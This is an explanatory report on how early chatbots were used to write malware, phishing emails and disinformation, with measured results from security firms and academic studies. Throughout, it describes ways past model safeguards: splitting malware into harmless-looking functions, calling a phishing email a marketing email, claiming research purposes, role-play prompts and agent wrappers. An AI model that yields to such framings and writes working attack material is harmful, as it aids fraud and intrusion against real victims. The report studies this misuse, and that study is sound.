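When a model answers a harmful question, it has often detected the harm, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied the numbers that open-weight models compute internally while processing a prompt, and found one pattern that tracked whether the request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model would refuse.

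To check that the patterns were different, the researchers artificially strengthened each one while the model read a harmless request, then asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer from no to yes, but strengthening the refusal pattern usually didn't, even though it made the model refuse ordinary harmless requests.

Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern strong. In some sense, the model had correctly classified the request as harmful and still answered it. This complicates the idea of mismatched generalization, because a reworded request can work even when the model detects the harm.

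*HARC* (2026) found that some jailbreaks suppressed the signal for harm and others the signal for refusal. It also found that models that failed to detect harm in a prompt often detected it while writing the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that the internal signal became clearer as a harmful answer went on. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers traced a jailbreak that tricked a model into starting to write dangerous instructions "without realizing it". The model then continued partly because of pressure to follow grammatical rules.

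If the model already contains the information, a safeguard could use it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harmfulness pattern directly. On persuasion jailbreaks against the Chinese model Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, are less hopeful that the weakness can be removed completely. They show mathematically that small changes to a harmful request can keep its meaning but move the model from refusing towards answering. To cancel the effect of all such changes, a developer would have to adjust the same parts of the network that produce useful answers for everyone else. Under their assumptions, there is therefore a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

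### Why stricter rules were no simple cure

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot wants something harmless. OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse more or added a stricter filter, but either change would probably have blocked some harmless requests too.

Suppose that users send 10 million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. A filter more accurate than all but a few real filters in 2022 catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

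| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,900 | 99,900 |
| Let through | 100 | 9,890,100 |

About ten of every eleven blocked requests are harmless. If the provider makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, it stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks another 99,900 harmless ones. That is 1,110 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped.

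That is not worth it if the 90 people wanted phishing emails like those people already receive, but it may be if even one of them wanted usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. A provider therefore has reason to be much stricter about some subjects than others, though the early usage policies put very different dangers in one list.

The harmless requests that models refuse tend to resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program written in the programming language Python. A model that has learned to associate "kill" with harm may refuse it. The problem is common enough that *OR-Bench* (2024) assembled 80,000 prompts to measure it and tested 32 models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that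 one method of safety training, R2D, made models refuse more harmful requests but often many more harmless ones as well. With the paper's own method, models still refused some harmless requests.

Better filters, including some newer classifiers, can reduce both kinds of error at once. But the 99% in the example is generous, because a person who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and one person's successful wording may work for thousands of others who copy it. However, an account with 99 blocked requests is easy for the provider to notice.

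Filters may also be unable to catch every harmful request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, using assumptions from cryptography, that for some models no efficient filter can reliably identify harmful prompts. The proof uses deliberately contrived models, so it does not show that the same is true of ordinary chatbots. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested real models and found that extra filtering lowered the rate of harmful answers until it leveled off above zero. They identified harm largely by keywords, a crude method that could account for some of the answers still counted as harmful.

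Even a filter that classified every message correctly would miss a forbidden task split into harmless parts, because the harm would appear only when the user combined the answers.

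## What malware did people produce with ChatGPT?

Malware is easy to split up in this way because most of its parts also have honest uses. An infostealer, which collects files or passwords and sends them to an attacker, copies and uploads files much as backup software does. Ransomware encrypts files, scrambling them so that only someone with the key can read them, as does software that protects confidential documents. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher quoted in NYU's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*, said that legitimate software does almost everything malware does. The main difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed to it, which a request for code does not show.

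A competent programmer could therefore get useful pieces from ChatGPT without a jailbreak. In early 2023 it was less clear whether someone who could not program would get working malware.

### Check Point's demonstration

On December 19, 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) of the security company Check Point published *OpwnAI*, which describes an attack whose parts came from OpenAI's models. They made it a rule not to write any code themselves. ChatGPT wrote an email that claimed to come from a web-hosting company, then a small program to hide in the attached spreadsheet. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produced the program that the spreadsheet would download, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer. OpenAI's website displayed the email with a warning that it might violate the content policy. The researchers mention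 no jailbreak, only repeated requests for better versions.

They still contributed a good deal. They knew which parts an attack needs and how the parts fit together. They also recognized that ChatGPT's first program for the spreadsheet, which a beginner might have kept, was "very naive" and asked for another.

Ben-Moshe and colleagues write at the start that they executed the attack, but near the end that all that remains is to execute it, so it is unclear whether they ran it from beginning to end. They do show a second tool running, which used a short program they wrote to request new code from Codex whenever the attacker typed an instruction in English. This is some evidence that the output worked, which is step two of the four-step scale. The attack had no victim, and the researchers concede that simple precautions would stop it. They did not compare it with what three professionals could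 have written or downloaded in the same time.

### Three posts on criminal forums

Check Point next looked for criminals doing the same thing. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on January 6, describes three posts on underground forums from late December.

On December 21, a forum member called USDoD posted a program for encrypting files and said it was the first he had ever written. Another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, and USDoD confirmed that OpenAI had given him a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script". Check Point found that the program was a jumble of functions for encrypting, decrypting and signing files, all of which have legitimate uses. It judged that someone could turn the program into ransomware by correcting its errors and making it run without the user's involvement. The case therefore reaches only step one, and even that depends on USDoD's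 own account.

Check Point inferred that USDoD had little technical skill, but he was an experienced criminal. He sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks, and had recently shared what was allegedly the database of InfraGard, an FBI partnership with private companies. If he had no programmer, ChatGPT may have let him work without one.

The infostealer appeared on December 29, in a thread called "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware". Its author said he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware that security researchers had described publicly. Check Point confirmed that the code was a basic infostealer, which searched a computer for 12 common types of file and sent copies to the attacker without encryption, so other people might have been able to read them too. The same author posted a program that secretly downloaded and ran PuTTY, a legitimate tool for connecting to other computers.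 Check Point noted that a user could easily make it download malware instead.

That is reasonable evidence for step two, though Check Point does not mention running the infostealer and could not establish how much of it ChatGPT had written. The author did not need much help, since he had already shared a password-stealing program and pirated copies of Android spyware. Check Point thought he was posting examples for less skilled criminals to use, but reported no case of anyone using them.

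In the third post, on New Year's Eve, a user promised to show how to build an illegal online marketplace with ChatGPT. The code they published looked up the current prices of three cryptocurrencies. A marketplace would need that for its payment system, but so would any legal shop that accepts cryptocurrency. The post reached step one because ChatGPT had answered, but there was no reason for a safeguard to block that code.

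Check Point Research concluded that some of its cases "clearly showed" that many criminals using OpenAI's tools could not program at all. Three posts cannot show that, and only one of the three writers called himself a beginner. Another was plainly experienced, and Check Point gives no background for the third. Elsewhere the company was more careful. It called the tools in the posts "pretty basic" and wrote that it was too early to know whether criminals would adopt ChatGPT.

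News reports made the cases sound a little worse. According to Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware*, the encryption program needed only "a few minor problems" fixed to become ransomware, but Check Point had not called the problems minor. In *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that such malware was now "in the wild", a phrase that usually means criminals are using it on victims. He thought the code was not very good but gave unskilled hackers new abilities. One of his readers, Stéphane Bortzmeyer, replied that ChatGPT makes big mistakes that only an expert can spot, and suspected that Check Point wanted publicity.

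### Malware that asks a model for its code

Two security companies soon proposed a more worrying use for ChatGPT, which was to create polymorphic malware. Antivirus software often recognizes malware by its resemblance to known samples. Polymorphic malware is designed to avoid this by changing its code from one copy to the next while doing the same thing. Criminals had used the technique long before ChatGPT, but a language model can rewrite code in many more ways than a simple scrambling program.

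In January 2023, CyberArk described ransomware that would get its harmful code from ChatGPT after reaching the victim's computer. It would test the code and request more until some worked. According to ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT*, the researchers called this "relatively straightforward" to build. In March, HYAS announced BlackMamba, a keylogger that obtained its code from a language model in much the same way. HYAS's *BlackMamba Research Whitepaper* claims that this makes it difficult for endpoint detection and response software to intervene, even though such software watches what programs do instead of only checking their code against known samples. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) reported that the demonstration showed the potential for "undetectable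 malware".

SentinelOne asked in the title of its article *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* whether the malware was "Scareware or a Wake-up Call". SentinelOne sells EDR, so it had a commercial reason to downplay the threat, while HYAS had a commercial reason to emphasize it.

In *Insights into the AI-based cyberthreats landscape* (2023), Gen Digital, which owns the antivirus brands Norton and Avast, noted that most such demonstrations came from security firms and from criminals trying out the technology. It considered the approach more complicated than criminals' existing methods. It also argued that a language model changes how someone writes malware but not what the malware does, and it had not yet seen a model invent a new way to infect a computer. A keylogger still has to record what someone types, however often its code changes, so software that watches for that behavior may catch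 it.

Malware that gets its code from ChatGPT is also vulnerable because it needs a connection to OpenAI and a working account, which OpenAI can close. An attacker could avoid this by putting a language model inside the malware, but *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that the models researchers had tried running locally needed server-class hardware. Few victims have such hardware, so the paper looks at much smaller models.

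### Testing whether the code worked

Academic researchers ran the code that the models wrote, which the jailbreak study by Shen and colleagues had not done.

In the 2023 study *GPThreats-3*, Marcus Botacin first tried to get malware from GPT-3 just by asking for it. GPT-3 tended to write an essay about malware instead. When Botacin insisted on code, it produced fragments, such as a few lines that checked which key someone was pressing, but no usable program.

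Botacin then divided the work into ten small functions that malware often contains and asked for each one 100 times. Depending on the function, 60% to 99% of the answers compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a program, and 10% to 90% did what Botacin had asked. Deleting a file worked most often. Botacin concluded that GPT-3 was better at simple functions, but the results support this only loosely. A five-line function that checked whether someone was analyzing the program worked 10% of the time, while the longest function, at 37 lines, worked 30% of the time.

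GPT-3 needed at most five attempts to produce a working version of each of the ten functions. An automated system combined them into a working program in 67 seconds. However, Botacin had planned the program beforehand and written scripts to correct GPT-3's most common mistakes. On its own, GPT-3 could join no more than five of the functions.

None of this involved a jailbreak. Botacin split up the task only because GPT-3 could not manage the whole of it.

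The system could also produce many versions of the same malware. Botacin assembled 10,000 combinations, of which 4,820 worked, and submitted these to VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with about 70 antivirus programs. Between four and 55 of the programs detected each version. Botacin spread the submissions over two weeks, and the later ones were easier to detect, apparently because the antivirus companies had updated their products. An attacker would therefore have had an advantage for only a few days, and only if he could build such a system. Botacin suggested that skilled criminals might build one and supply it to others.

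In *An Attacker's Dream?*, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues (2023) tested newer models in May 2023. They tried to make seven kinds of malware and two attack tools, including ransomware, a keylogger and a program that floods a website with traffic. They used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, another GPT-3.5 model called text-davinci-003, and Auto-GPT, a program that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and writes its own prompts for OpenAI's models. They also tried five highly rated jailbreaks from a website that collected them. With ChatGPT, they tried each request up to five times.

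| Method | Programs for which they got code, out of nine |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a jailbreak | 6 |
| ChatGPT with a jailbreak (five tested) | 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3 |
| text-davinci-003 without a jailbreak | 9 |
| Auto-GPT, given only the type of program | 0 |
| Auto-GPT, given a list of what the program should do | 9 |

ChatGPT wrote six of the nine programs without a jailbreak, partly because it reacted to words like "malware" and could miss a request that described the same thing differently. Four of the jailbreaks worked better than asking plainly, but one worked worse. Someone who tried one popular prompt once could easily have concluded that ChatGPT's safeguards were strong.

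The results for the other two systems were more awkward for OpenAI, because users only had to choose a different way to reach its models. The company offered text-davinci-003 on its own website for developers, where the researchers suspected that the safeguards were not switched on. Auto-GPT got code for requests that ChatGPT had refused, although the researchers say the same model was behind both. They think Auto-GPT's automatic instructions about what role to play worked like a jailbreak.

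Almost every program needed repairs. The repairs took an average of 42 minutes for ChatGPT's code, 30 for Auto-GPT's and 25 for text-davinci-003's. These averages do not show which system was best, because the same developers repaired ChatGPT's code first and learned as they went. One of ChatGPT's programs needed no repairs, and the slowest to repair took less than 90 minutes.

On average, only 13% of the products on VirusTotal detected the programs. Five leading antivirus products that the researchers installed themselves had average detection rates between 22% and 29%, but a leading EDR product detected none of the programs. These programs did not rewrite themselves as BlackMamba did, so at least one EDR product could miss an ordinary keylogger too. When the researchers used jailbroken ChatGPT to disguise the code it had written, the range of detection rates on VirusTotal rose from 4–26%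 to 9–30%, probably because it used simple tricks that antivirus companies had known for years.

Neither study included new malware that a person had written without a language model, so it is unclear whether the low detection rates had anything to do with AI. Antivirus software often misses a program it has never seen. The studies also do not show how much time the models saved, because nobody timed the same developers writing the programs themselves or adapting code from the internet.

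The studies differ on how much code a model could write at once. GPT-3 failed to write whole programs, while the GPT-3.5 models wrote some programs of about 400 lines that needed a little repair. Vague requests failed in Botacin's tests and in all nine Auto-GPT tests. The user still had to know roughly what the malware should do and be able to fix it. Pa Pa and colleagues add that a ransomware gang also needs servers to control its malware, a way to negotiate with victims and a payment method that the police cannot trace.

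Gen Digital concluded the same summer that generative AI was "unlikely to drastically alter the landscape of malware generation". Its staff had also asked models for code that behaved like malware and found many errors, some of them hard to notice. Once a request triggered ChatGPT's safeguards, the staff had to start a new conversation. They expected beginners to give up and copy code from public websites such as GitHub, where plenty was available. Criminals could also use existing programs for building malware, which had no such safeguards.

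Gen Digital gives no figures for these tests, so its account is weaker evidence than the academic studies. But a company that sells antivirus software has little to gain from telling customers that a new threat is small. Its findings also fit those of Pa Pa and colleagues fairly well, since half an hour of fixing code is a minor inconvenience for a programmer but an obstacle for someone who cannot tell what is wrong. Gen Digital expected more change in phishing than in malware, and warned that its conclusion about malware might not hold if criminals got models without safeguards, such as the recently advertised WormGPT.

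### The criminal cases

Ryuki Hayashi, a former factory worker from Kawasaki, Japan, is the best-documented beginner who tried to make malware with AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Tokyo police arrested Hayashi, then 25, in May 2024 over a program resembling ransomware that he had made in March 2023. He had learned online how to question chatbots and used several free AI tools, which the report does not name. He allegedly asked them roundabout questions to avoid refusals, then combined the answers. Hayashi admitted the allegations and told police that he wanted "easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI. He told Kyodo News that the work took less than six hours, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*.

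He does not seem to have managed to use it. Police believed that he had failed to obtain another program he needed to run the malware, and that it had harmed nobody. They found it only because they had arrested him two months earlier for allegedly using false identification to get a SIM card.

In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Hayashi of creating a computer virus and gave him a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays a report that this was the country's first conviction for a crime involving generative AI. The case shows that a determined beginner could get past the safeguards and collect much of what he needed. It gives no evidence for step three, because Hayashi was convicted of making the program, not using it.

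On November 20, 2023, a company in Hangzhou, China, told police that ransomware had disabled its systems. The attackers demanded 20,000 Tether, an amount of cryptocurrency worth about $20,000. Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023) reports that police arrested two suspects in Inner Mongolia on November 30 and two in Beijing the next day. The four admitted to writing the ransomware, using ChatGPT to improve their programs, breaking into the company's systems and demanding the ransom. Coco Feng's *ChatGPT-aided ransomware in China results in four arrests* describes it as the first such case in China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. Both articles appeared soon after the arrests and give no outcome in court.

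All four suspects had qualifications in network security and had worked for large internet companies, so they probably could have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. Neither article mentions a jailbreak, and the suspects may not have needed one to get help with improving a program. Hayashi depended on AI and harmed nobody, whereas the Hangzhou suspects harmed a company, though it is unknown how much ChatGPT added to that harm.

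### What later models could do

Models have become much better at programming since 2023, but their safeguards against malware remained weak for some time. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of test questions, describes a 2024 test called RMCBench, in which 11 models, including GPT-4, were given 473 requests for malicious code. The models refused only 28.7% of the requests. They refused 40.4% of those written as ordinary descriptions, but only 11.5% of those that included some code and asked for more.

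RMCBench measured only refusals. Another test in the review, RedCode-Gen, examined the programs and found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, wrote more sophisticated and effective malware. RedCode-Gen relied on VirusTotal to recognize the programs as malicious, so malware that escaped detection would count as a failure, and the test may underrate the best models.

*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* cites a study which found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot could write malware that ordinary security software had difficulty detecting, once a user had bypassed their safeguards. ChatGPT was clearly worse at this in 2023, when the changes it made to disguise its code made the code easier to detect. Companies have since released stronger models than these.

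Dolan-Gavitt predicted that if ChatGPT could not write code to exploit flaws in real software, a model released in the next couple of years would. In Botacin's tests, GPT-3 reproduced two famous attacks, probably because examples were common online, but failed at two more recent ones. By the time of the Fable 5 affair in 2026, even Anthropic's weaker models could write such code.

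## Did AI-written phishing fool people?

Gen Digital expected language models to change phishing more than malware. That was reasonable because an email with a clumsy sentence can still persuade someone, while a single mistake can stop a program from running. Spear phishing is phishing that includes details about the recipient, such as a job title, a colleague's name or a recent project. It tends to fool a larger share of people than a mass mailing, but someone has to look up the details and write each message.

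### Why a rule against phishing is hard to enforce

A phishing email that impersonates a personnel department can match a real one word for word, since both give staff a link and a deadline. The criminal can add the false name and harmful link that make the email fraudulent after the chatbot has written the text, so the request to the chatbot need not reveal the fraud.

In early 2023, while preparing a Harvard experiment for *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write a phishing email. It refused, but complied when they explained that they were researchers. After an update, that explanation stopped working, so they asked for the email without calling it phishing, and ChatGPT wrote it. The email offered students a Starbucks gift card, as a real Starbucks email might. The researchers concluded that only the intention separates a good phishing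 email from a marketing email, so preventing ChatGPT from writing phishing emails would also prevent many legitimate uses.

Andy Patel, of the Finnish security company WithSecure, got access to GPT-3 about a month before ChatGPT came out and started by making phishing emails, according to an interview on The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 2.25.23* (2023). Patel and Sattler's resulting report, *Creatively malicious prompt engineering* (2023), has chapters on phishing, harassment and fake news. They searched for instructions that made GPT-3 produce the text they wanted. WithSecure's press release, *AI-generated texts could increase people's exposure to threats* (2023), called nearly universal access to such models "a turning point in human history", but the experiments did not test the emails on potential recipients.

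In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to write personal messages addressed to more than 600 British MPs. GPT-4 produced a small program to collect the Wikipedia page of every MP elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 turned the pages into short biographies, which the models used to write the messages. In one sample, a constituent praises the MP's record, mentions the MP's trade-union family and asks for comments on an attached report about inequality. A real constituent could send the same message, and it becomes an attack only if the constituent is invented and the attachment contains malware.

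OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for spear phishing, so Hazell avoided asking for it directly. Each message cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the main steps in a few hours. The messages seemed realistic to Hazell, though he admitted that parts were exaggerated or contrived. No MP received one, so, like the email in Check Point's demonstration, they show only that a model would write phishing messages when asked.

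### How many people clicked

Other researchers did send their emails. IBM tested the staff of a healthcare company, and Stephanie Carruthers, whose job at IBM is writing phishing emails, described the test in the company's publication Security Intelligence. Heiding and colleagues tested Harvard students, and most of the same team tested another university group for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these comparisons, which covered about 9,000 employees of a large public university.

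None of the researchers warned the recipients that phishing was coming. The table gives the share who clicked the link.

| Recipients | Everyday phishing email | Human expert's email | AI's email | AI's email with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 healthcare staff | – | 14% | 11% | – |
| 112 students, 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| 9,129 university employees | – | 10.9% | 12.2% | – |
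| 101 university volunteers, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

For the 112 students, the lower figure in each range counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out people who never responded to anything.

According to ABA Banking Journal, 14% of recipients clicked on the phishing email that IBM's experts wrote, and 11% clicked on ChatGPT's. About 800 people received each email, so the difference was roughly 24 clicks. If the two emails were equally effective, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experts had also found out that the company had just started a wellness program, and they wrote a survey about it, while ChatGPT was told only the industry and wrote about career advancement. Staff reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious more often. Still, both emails beat the company's usual click rate, which was 8% according to Vumetric's *Generative AI Can Write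 Phishing Emails, But Humans Are Better At It* (2023). Two other organizations had agreed to take part but withdrew after reading the emails because they expected too many people to click.

In a fairer comparison, Bethany and colleagues gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three assignments, none of which mentioned phishing. They lightly edited the professional's emails so that each pair matched in subject, apparent sender and urgency. GPT-4 did slightly better overall, almost entirely because of one email about glasses for a solar eclipse, which 10.3% of recipients clicked, against 6.7% for the human version. Click rates depended much more on the email's story than on who wrote it. With either writer, about 21% of people clicked when the email seemed to come from their own supervisor, and fewer than 5% when a stranger offered them a job.

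Clicking a phishing link also doesn't always lead to theft. In the same study, 11.5% of people clicked, but only 5.1% entered any data. The emails had an advantage that most criminals lack, because they appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters. The university estimated that about 5% of phishing attacks normally got past those filters.

The experiment on students had only about 28 people in each group, all of whom had agreed to receive marketing emails for a study. The V-Triad, a set of rules for writing deceptive emails that one of the researchers, Arun Vishwanath, had published, got the best results. The V-Triad email had a logo and named the university. GPT-4's unaided email did not name the university. A small change to the request would have fixed that, so the email's lower score may reflect the request more than the model. Heiding and colleagues estimated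 that preparing emails for all 112 students took five minutes with GPT-4, about two hours with GPT-4 and the V-Triad together, and almost ten hours with the V-Triad alone.

In 2024, the team automated the research as well. Its tool used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each volunteer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email based on the results. The information was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers and about the wrong person for 4%. As before, the models refused requests for a "phishing" email but would usually write the same email if the request called it something else. They never refused to do the research. The researchers took 34 minutes per person to do all this by hand. Using the tool cost about four cents per person.

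The matching 54% click rates are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so one click changed a group's rate by about four percentage points. The tool tailored each email to its recipient, whereas the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Heiding and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement on the previous year's AI emails, but the two years are hard to compare because the story in the emails had changed from a gift card to a research project and the human experts' click rate had fallen from at least 69% to 54%. Still, together with the larger university study, the experiment makes it likely that by 2024 a model could write a phishing email about as persuasive as a professional's.

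### Older volunteers and later surveys

In 2025, reporters tried to get six chatbots to write emails for defrauding older people. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* found that most refused when the purpose was obvious but complied after mild coaxing or a simple cover story. The same request could bring a refusal in one conversation and an email in the next.

Reuters reporters chose the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, and Fred Heiding of Harvard sent them to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Test emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent to their employees had a success rate of 5.8%, according to Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report.

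The 11% makes the chatbots look almost twice as effective as the emails in Proofpoint's figure, but the 11% is per person and Proofpoint's figure is per email. Most volunteers got more than one email, and 12 of the 268 emails sent (4.5%) worked. The groups were also very different, and volunteers who knew they were in a study of emails may have been unusually careful. More seriously, nobody in the study received an email written by a human. The study is good evidence that chatbots can write emails that fool some older people, but not that those emails are better than the scams they already receive.

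Heiding and Lermen also sent 40 requests to each of six models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least, while the other four each complied with at least one type of request at least 70% of the time. One type mentioned no crime, such as a request for a message from a grandchild in trouble who needs money quickly. The researchers counted compliance as a failure of the safeguards, but a model that always refused such requests would also refuse to help grandchildren who really needed the money.

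Two studies asked people for their opinions of emails instead of counting clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written spear phishing less suspicious than real spear phishing and, on average, even less suspicious than harmless emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using up to four levels of detail about their jobs. GPT-4o was given only the workplace at the lowest level, with a coworker's name and a shared project included by the highest. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. However, the participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, and wrong or vague details made them more suspicious.

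### Why fewer clicks can earn more

If AI emails were only about as persuasive as human ones, they mainly saved attackers work. In IBM's test, ChatGPT's phishing email did worse than the human-written one. Each went to 800 people, according to SecurityWeek. ChatGPT took five minutes to write its email, while Carruthers's team usually needs about 16 hours for one, including the company research that TechRepublic describes.

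Suppose an attacker values an hour of work at $50. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff and the average payoff is $136, as Heiding and colleagues assumed in their 2024 study, the attacker earns an average of $3.20 per click.

| | Human experts | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 800 | 800 |
| Clicks | 112 | 88 |
| Cost of labor | $800 | $4 |
| Labor cost per click | $7.14 | $0.05 |
| Income | $358 | $282 |
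| Profit or loss | −$442 | +$277 |

The experts get 24 more clicks but still lose money. Their email would do better with more recipients, because the labor cost stays the same while the number of extra clicks grows. With these numbers, it overtakes ChatGPT's at about 8,300 recipients. But an email about one company's wellness program is useful only at that company, and few employers have that many staff.

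The five-minute figure slightly understates the work involved, because it seems to leave out the time IBM spent experimenting to arrive at its five prompts. But an attacker could do that work once and reuse the prompts on other companies. Saving time also matters less when one target is worth a great deal. Someone trying to fool a finance director who can approve large transfers may be willing to spend 16 hours on a slightly better email.

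Hazell thought the lower cost would matter most for ordinary people. An attacker who has to research each target by hand will choose the richest or most powerful people, but when each message costs a few cents, writing personally to ordinary people can also be profitable.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that developing a tool like theirs would take about 260 hours and cost around $16,000. It would break even after about 2,900 to 54,000 targets, depending on how many clicks led to money. They had no reliable data on that, so they used rates from legitimate marketing. They also left out the work of turning a click into money, and acknowledged that their profit estimates are probably too high.

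AI may also make phishing easier to catch. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. Its explanations often cited the sender's address, which a chatbot writing the email may never receive. An inbox filter therefore has a better chance of recognizing the fraud than a safeguard in the chatbot. But 18 genuine emails are too few to establish that the model would leave genuine mail alone, because a filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

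### The claims that phishing had soared

Cheaper phishing should lead to more of it, and security companies soon reported steep rises. Hazell cites one of them, Darktrace, which found 135% more "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

That figure covers only attacks that Darktrace classed as novel, among its own customers, over a very short period. Criminals' emails can become more varied without becoming more numerous or more successful. Darktrace also can't blame ChatGPT on the basis of a count of attacks, because the count doesn't show which emails a chatbot wrote or whether the senders would have sent fewer without it.

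Phishing had also risen steeply without ChatGPT. Bethany and colleagues cite the security company Zscaler, which reported 47.2% more phishing attacks in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. At the university they studied, phishing incidents rose from 1,947 in 2022 to 2,245 in 2023 (about 15%), and they suggest that language models may be to blame. The two counts measure different things, but a direct comparison would suggest that phishing grew more slowly after ChatGPT's release.

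The most dramatic number cited comes from Vade Secure, which reported a 973% increase in phishing web addresses aimed at Bank of America in the third quarter of 2023. That number counts web addresses, not emails, and covers only one brand, so it could have jumped because a few criminals switched from imitating another bank to imitating Bank of America.

Official figures have similar problems. Heiding and colleagues report that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. That is an increase of about 160%, though they give it as over 200%. ChatGPT was public for the last 13 months of that period, and figures for 2019 and 2023 alone cannot show when the rise took place. The number of complaints also depends on how many victims report.

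IBM, which sells phishing tests, was more cautious than the companies reporting steep rises. Carruthers wrote in 2023 that IBM's researchers had not seen wide-scale use of generative AI in current campaigns, although criminals were advertising tools for the purpose. In December 2024, an FBI alert quoted by Reuters warned that criminals were using generative AI "to commit fraud on a larger scale". In 2025, the head of cyberfraud at the bank BMO told Reuters he was convinced criminals were using AI to work faster. The bank was blocking at least 150,000 phishing emails to its staff every month. He may well have been right, but the number of blocked emails also depends on how good the filters are.

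## How readily did the models write disinformation, and did it matter?

A phisher can profit from a single click, but someone spreading disinformation usually needs many people to see a false story and believe it. A chatbot helps mainly with writing the story.

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disinformation from a chatbot's mistakes, using the word only for false content that someone creates or spreads in order to mislead. It attributes that intent to the user, not the model. ChatGPT makes an error when it invents a source for a student who wanted a real one. It may give the same answer to someone who wants a fake source for a claim they know is false, and publishing that answer is disinformation. Making a model more accurate reduces errors but may worsen disinformation,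 because a model that has learned more facts can write more convincing falsehoods.

As with malware and fraud, OpenAI's Moderation filter did not list disinformation, so the main obstacle was the model's own refusal.

### NewsGuard's 100 false stories

NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news websites, keeps a database of widely circulated false stories, which contained 1,131 in January 2023. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, chose 100 that dated from before 2022, because ChatGPT's training data mostly ended in 2021. They asked ChatGPT to write up each story, for example as an article, essay or script, and tried up to five times when it resisted. ChatGPT wrote up 80 of the 100 stories.

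One article promoted ivermectin, a drug for treating parasites, as a treatment for Covid-19. It claimed that a study had found the drug cut hospital admissions by as much as 83%, but NewsGuard could find no such study. Some answers advised readers to consult a doctor, usually after several false paragraphs, but a user could delete that advice. ChatGPT refused some requests, including one for an article in Donald Trump's voice claiming that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.

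The prompts that NewsGuard published contain nothing like the DAN text, but many asked ChatGPT to write as a particular person or news outlet. This mild form of role-play may explain why it complied so often. A slightly later version of the model answered almost none of Shen and colleagues' plainly worded questions about fraud, a topic that included disinformation.

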